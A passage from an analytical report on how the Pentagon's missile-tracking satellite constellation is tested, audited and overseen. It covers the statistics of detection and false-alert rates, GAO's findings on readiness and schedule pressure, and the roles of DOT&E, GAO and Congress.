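| Launches of opportunity | Detection of real rockets without a cue | Performance on dim targets and most enemy missiles | Only if a real salvo occurs |
| New software beside old | Differences on the same live data | Errors that both versions make | Only if a real salvo occurs |

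Engineers can use recorded images to test every new version of the software on the same clouds and glint. But one year of images from a single satellite would fill about 52,600 of Tranche 0's ten-minute recordings, so those recordings cover only a tiny part of the conditions a satellite will encounter. Engineers can also add 200 simulated missiles to the images to see whether the tracker keeps up, but this does not test how the real sensor would respond to 200 plumes or whether the links would carry all the messages in time.

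Simulated tests are easy to repeat. *Next Generation Multitarget Trackers* (2021), which compares random-finite-set filters with neural networks, used 1,000 simulated runs and scored the results with the GOSPA metric. But simulated missiles and clouds behave only as their programmers expected. The Pentagon's simulations also have gaps. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, reports that the department's top weapons tester was concerned about the tools needed to assess new interceptors against evolving threats. According to the headline, the Missile Defense Agency had withdrawn funding from a simulation project.

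Planned tests use real missiles, but there are few of them. If the software detects the missile in all of n tests, the lowest detection probability that is consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

D = 0.05^(1/n)

If the software detects ten missiles in ten tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of detecting a missile is at least 74 per cent. To show at the same confidence that the probability is at least 99 per cent, the software would have to detect 299 missiles in a row. The crews would also have to work without advance knowledge of the launches.

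The missile-defence chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows the scale of such tests. The report comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office. The chapter covers the ability of the Navy's Aegis system to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic missile and carry out a simulated engagement. That result is valuable, but it concerns a single missile, and no country is likely to launch 200 at once to test its tracking software. DOT&E also describes gaps in the ability to test long-range weapons and sensors that work together over a network.

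Launches of opportunity are much more common. According to *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, the launch on 10 October 2026 was the year's 111th Falcon 9 flight, or about one every two and a half days. At that rate, a global constellation could make 299 attempts to detect a launch without a cue in just over two years. But a Falcon 9 is a large, bright rocket that leaves from a few well-known sites. Detecting it 299 times would be little evidence that the constellation could detect a missile that burns out in a minute, and almost none that it could detect a glider.

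Real attacks also provide launches of opportunity. A recording of a salvo like Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024 would be the best available evidence about a large raid, although another country's missiles might look different and fly in a different pattern.

**Running new software beside old** lets crews keep using the trusted version while engineers study the differences. Suppose the old version reports 95 launches and the new one 96, with 92 on both lists, for a total of 99 different launches. If their misses were independent, the true total would be about 95 × 96 / 92, or 99.1, so together they would have missed almost nothing. But if both use the same clutter filter and a cloud edge hides a launch from both, the comparison cannot reveal it. A satellite's processor may also be unable to run both versions at once, in which case the second has to run on the ground with raw images.

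### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that false alerts occur at random at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in time T is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

| Time without a false alert | Highest rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 a year |
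| 2 years, the interval between tranche orders | 1.5 a year |
| 5 years, a satellite's design life | 0.6 a year, or one in 20 months |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year, or one in ten years |

To show that a system produces fewer than one false alert in ten years, its operators would need to run it for 30 years without any. A single false alert in that time would extend the wait to about 47 years. By then the agency would have replaced the satellites about nine times and ordered more than 20 new tranches.

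Adding satellites does not shorten the wait. A hundred satellites accumulate 100 satellite-years of operation in one year, which puts the upper bound on the false-alert rate at 0.03 a year for each satellite. At that rate, the 100 satellites together would still produce three false alerts a year, the same bound as before.

Measuring each stage separately does not help by itself either. Suppose the satellites produce one false track a day and a later check has rejected all of them so far. After T days the check has handled T false tracks, so the chance that it accepts one could still be as high as 3/T. The rate of false alerts could then be as high as 3/T a day, the same bound as before. Engineers can do better only by testing the check on many extra false tracks, recorded or simulated, that resemble the ones it will receive in service.

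The bound limits what a clean record can prove, and the true rate may be far lower. Some earlier experience can also still count after an update. Experience with the clutter filter still counts if engineers change only the format of a message, but much less of it counts if they replace the filter or the sensor, and no formula gives the exact amount.

For rare false alerts, then, the case has to rest partly on engineering arguments and on checks by independent sensors.

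### What GAO found

GAO's January 2026 report is the most detailed public account of how the Space Development Agency has tested the Tracking Layer. The agency had planned a final Tranche 0 event for late 2022, in which the satellites would detect advanced threats such as hypersonic weapons without a cue, start tracks on them and send the data to the ground through the Transport Layer. In July 2024 the agency told GAO that it had reduced this event to a series of separate demonstrations, partly because calibrating the satellites in orbit had taken longer than expected. The first attempt to detect launches without a cue therefore moved to Tranche 1.

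A series of demonstrations can show that each part works, but not that the parts work together in time. GAO and the Pentagon disagree about what counts as success. After GAO (2025) examined the laser links, the Pentagon replied that the Space Development Agency had met its minimum goal for Tranche 0. GAO answered that the agency had lowered the goal. Setting the criteria for success in writing before a test would prevent most of this disagreement.

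GAO's finding on **technical readiness** bears most directly on the filtering software. The Pentagon rates technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that has succeeded in real missions. GAO generally considers satellite technology mature at level 6, which requires testing a prototype in a relevant environment. In August 2024, Space Development Agency documents listed tracking satellites as having reached level 6 before Tranche 1 began and level 7 before Tranche 2. GAO called this inaccurate because L3Harris was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit, and Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space had not demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit before those programmes began.

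A month earlier, the agency had rated Tranche 2 at level 8 and Tranche 1 at level 7, although the design of Tranche 2 was less advanced. The agency relied on informal assessments by the contractors and rated each satellite as a single unit, so the infrared payload and the flight software did not get their own ratings. One contractor rated its flight software at level 4 at the start of Tranche 1 and planned to bring it to level 6 by the main design review, but did not. A single rating for the whole satellite can hide a weakness like that or an immature clutter filter.

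The agency expects the Tranche 1 satellites to reach technology readiness level 9 after a final demonstration. GAO notes that a demonstration in an operational environment meets the definition of level 7, and that level 9 requires successful missions.

Schedule pressure has also affected testing. The agency launched the first Tranche 1 satellites with ground tests unfinished, and it considered changing test requirements so that it could launch sooner. It acknowledged that the risks ranged from satellites wearing out early to the military services refusing to accept them. One contractor told GAO that the two-year cycle led it to look for "band-aid" solutions and leave the underlying faults for a later tranche. For example, it might use software to work around a hardware problem in Tranche 1 and fix the hardware in Tranche 2. Such workarounds could add special cases to the filtering software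 that testers would have to know about.

The military commands that will use the data have had little influence on what the agency tests. The agency's Warfighter Council meets twice a year and is supposed to agree on requirements with them, but officials from Northern Command, Space Command and Strategic Command told GAO that the agency used the meetings to present decisions it had already made. When one command asked why a requirement was not in Tranche 3, the agency gave general reasons, such as cost or immature technology, without technical analysis. The commands also said nobody had asked for their views on the Tranche 0 missile-tracking demonstrations. The agency's director was surprised by some of these complaints, and agency officials said they were updating the council's charter.

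GAO made six recommendations. They call on the agency to:

- assess the readiness of each new critical technology, starting with Tranche 3
- set requirements together with the commands
- keep a ranked list of requirements it has postponed
- maintain one schedule for the whole architecture
- require cost data from contractors
- produce a reliable cost estimate.

In a letter of 16 December 2025, which GAO reprints, the Defense Department agreed with five recommendations and partly agreed with the one on cost data. For each of the five, it wrote only "Concur", with no plan or dates. The recommendations could matter beyond the Tracking Layer. Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026) notes that GAO found many of the same problems across the agency's whole network, including the Transport Layer and the ground systems.

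In early June 2026, GAO still listed all six as open, which means it had not confirmed any action that would close them. There seems to be no later public update. The agency may have done some of the work without GAO checking it, but in July it ordered another 36 satellites for Tranche 3, when the readiness assessments were supposed to start.

An internal military report seems to raise the same concern as GAO. News Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, says the unreleased report ranks the programme among the Space Force's lowest performers in 2025. The report also warns of "mission-critical defects" after launch and criticises a strategy that puts delivery ahead of "assured performance". The agency usually defends its speed on the grounds that threats are changing quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*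 (2026) challenges the idea that speed requires accepting immature technology, and suggests that insisting on mature technology could make rapid delivery easier.

The agency appears to be taking a more careful approach to Tranche 4. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Issues RFI for Tracking Layer Tranche 4 Demos* reports that on 20 October 2026 it asked companies for ideas it could test in orbit before its next round of production. It plans to offer contracts for flight demonstrations alongside production contracts. If the demonstrations finish before the production designs are fixed, the agency could avoid repeating what happened with Tranche 0. The request documents are classified or otherwise restricted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency plans to do the work in that order.

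### What an audit needs

If an archive contains only tracks, an auditor can identify false tracks by comparing them with other records, but can't detect missed missiles from the archive alone. An archive with tracks of 90 real missiles would look the same whether there had been 90 missiles or 900. Records from radars and geosynchronous satellites would reveal some of the missed missiles, but probably not dim gliders.

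Saving raw images only around alerts leaves the same gap, since a missed missile causes no alert. Sending them only when the links have spare capacity, as the agency plans for Tranche 1, creates another gap, because spare capacity is least likely during a large raid, when mistakes would matter most. Satellites could avoid both problems by also saving images at random times.

The next table estimates how much data each kind of record would require for the notional constellation of 100 satellites.

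| Record | Data per day | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Track messages | 43 gigabytes | False tracks and position errors |
| All detections, including those that joined no track | 370 gigabytes | Missiles that the tracking step lost |
| A random 1 per cent of raw images | 25 terabytes | Some of the missiles below the detection threshold |
| All raw images | 2.5 petabytes | Any missile visible in the data |

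Keeping every detection would let auditors check every step after the threshold at very little cost. The detections would take up about 134 terabytes a year, less than half of what the single CHIRP sensor produced in 27 months.

The random images would require more capacity. A ring of seven satellites would have to send down about 165 megabits a second, which a laser link could carry. If each satellite saved one random minute in every 100, and seven satellites could see a missile that burns for three minutes, the archive would contain some images of about a quarter of missed launches. Auditors could search these images with methods too slow for live warning, such as adding up the signal along many more paths.

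**Replay** means running the original data through the original software to see whether it gives the same result. Besides the data and the program, auditors need the thresholds, the list of noisy pixels, the satellite's position and clock data, the tracks the software was already following, and a log of who changed each setting and when. After NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, months of tests failed to reproduce the fault. Better records might have made it easier to reproduce.

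The software should also save the explanations it discards, with the probability it gave each one. An auditor could then check whether those probabilities were accurate. If 20 per cent of the discarded explanations that were given a 5 per cent chance later turn out to be correct, the software's probabilities are far too low.

**Secrecy and ownership** limit who can use such records. The government has good reason to keep its thresholds secret from enemies, and companies want to protect their code from competitors. GAO reports that concerns about proprietary information and competition caused difficulties even in the weekly meetings where contractors try to make their systems compatible.

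The agency buys its satellites through agreements that are exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules, so its access to a supplier's source code probably depends on what it negotiated in each one. It could require replay rights in Tranche 4, while several companies are still competing for the work. Reviewers with security clearances could then inspect the code and publish broad results, such as the number of false tracks per month, without revealing the thresholds.

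### Who can inspect the system

DOT&E has the clearest duty to judge the tests. Federal law requires it to report every year and to assess whether the operational testing of programmes under its oversight is adequate. Its head advises the defence secretary independently of the agencies that buy the weapons, but the office depends on those agencies for information. Pentagon test organisations were among the bodies that told GAO the Space Development Agency was not forthcoming about its progress. Officials at some of these bodies said they had learned things from the agency's social media posts, such as those on LinkedIn.

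DOT&E also has fewer staff than it used to. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave it with 46, about half as many as before. More recent figures do not seem to be public. DOT&E planned a fuller classified report on missile defence for February 2026, so the public can read only part of its assessment.

Military commands must also accept a new data source before warning crews may rely on it. The United States has a certification process for the systems that feed its attack assessments, but there seems to be no public account of who will certify the Tracking Layer, how many people will do the work or what false-alert rate they will require. This gap is serious because certifiers are best placed to insist on raw images and replay before crews start using the tracks.

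GAO can examine documents, visit contractors and publish what it finds, but it cannot order the Pentagon to act. Its audit of the Tracking Layer lasted from October 2023 to January 2026, and the report names nine staff. The Space Development Agency ordered 126 more tracking satellites during the audit. The Pentagon was supposed to comment on the draft within 30 days of receiving it in July 2025, but its reply is dated almost five months later. At that pace, GAO can audit how the Space Development Agency manages its testing but cannot check each software update.

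Congress has the strongest powers because it can withhold money, require tests by law and summon officials, but it also relies on people being willing to answer its questions. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before responding to congressional inquiries, and to withhold communications it considers privileged. Companies that do not comply could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The order came shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. That week, the White House counsel also told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

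The White House says the order protects confidential communications from congressional overreach. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She adds that whistleblower law would not protect a company from losing its contracts for answering Congress, so many companies may comply with the order while the courts consider it.

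Press accounts of the order do not say whether it covers questions from GAO, which works for Congress. If it does, it could greatly affect audits of the filtering software, because much of what the public knows about the late software upload, the trouble connecting the ground systems and the "band-aid" fixes comes from contractors who spoke to GAO's auditors.
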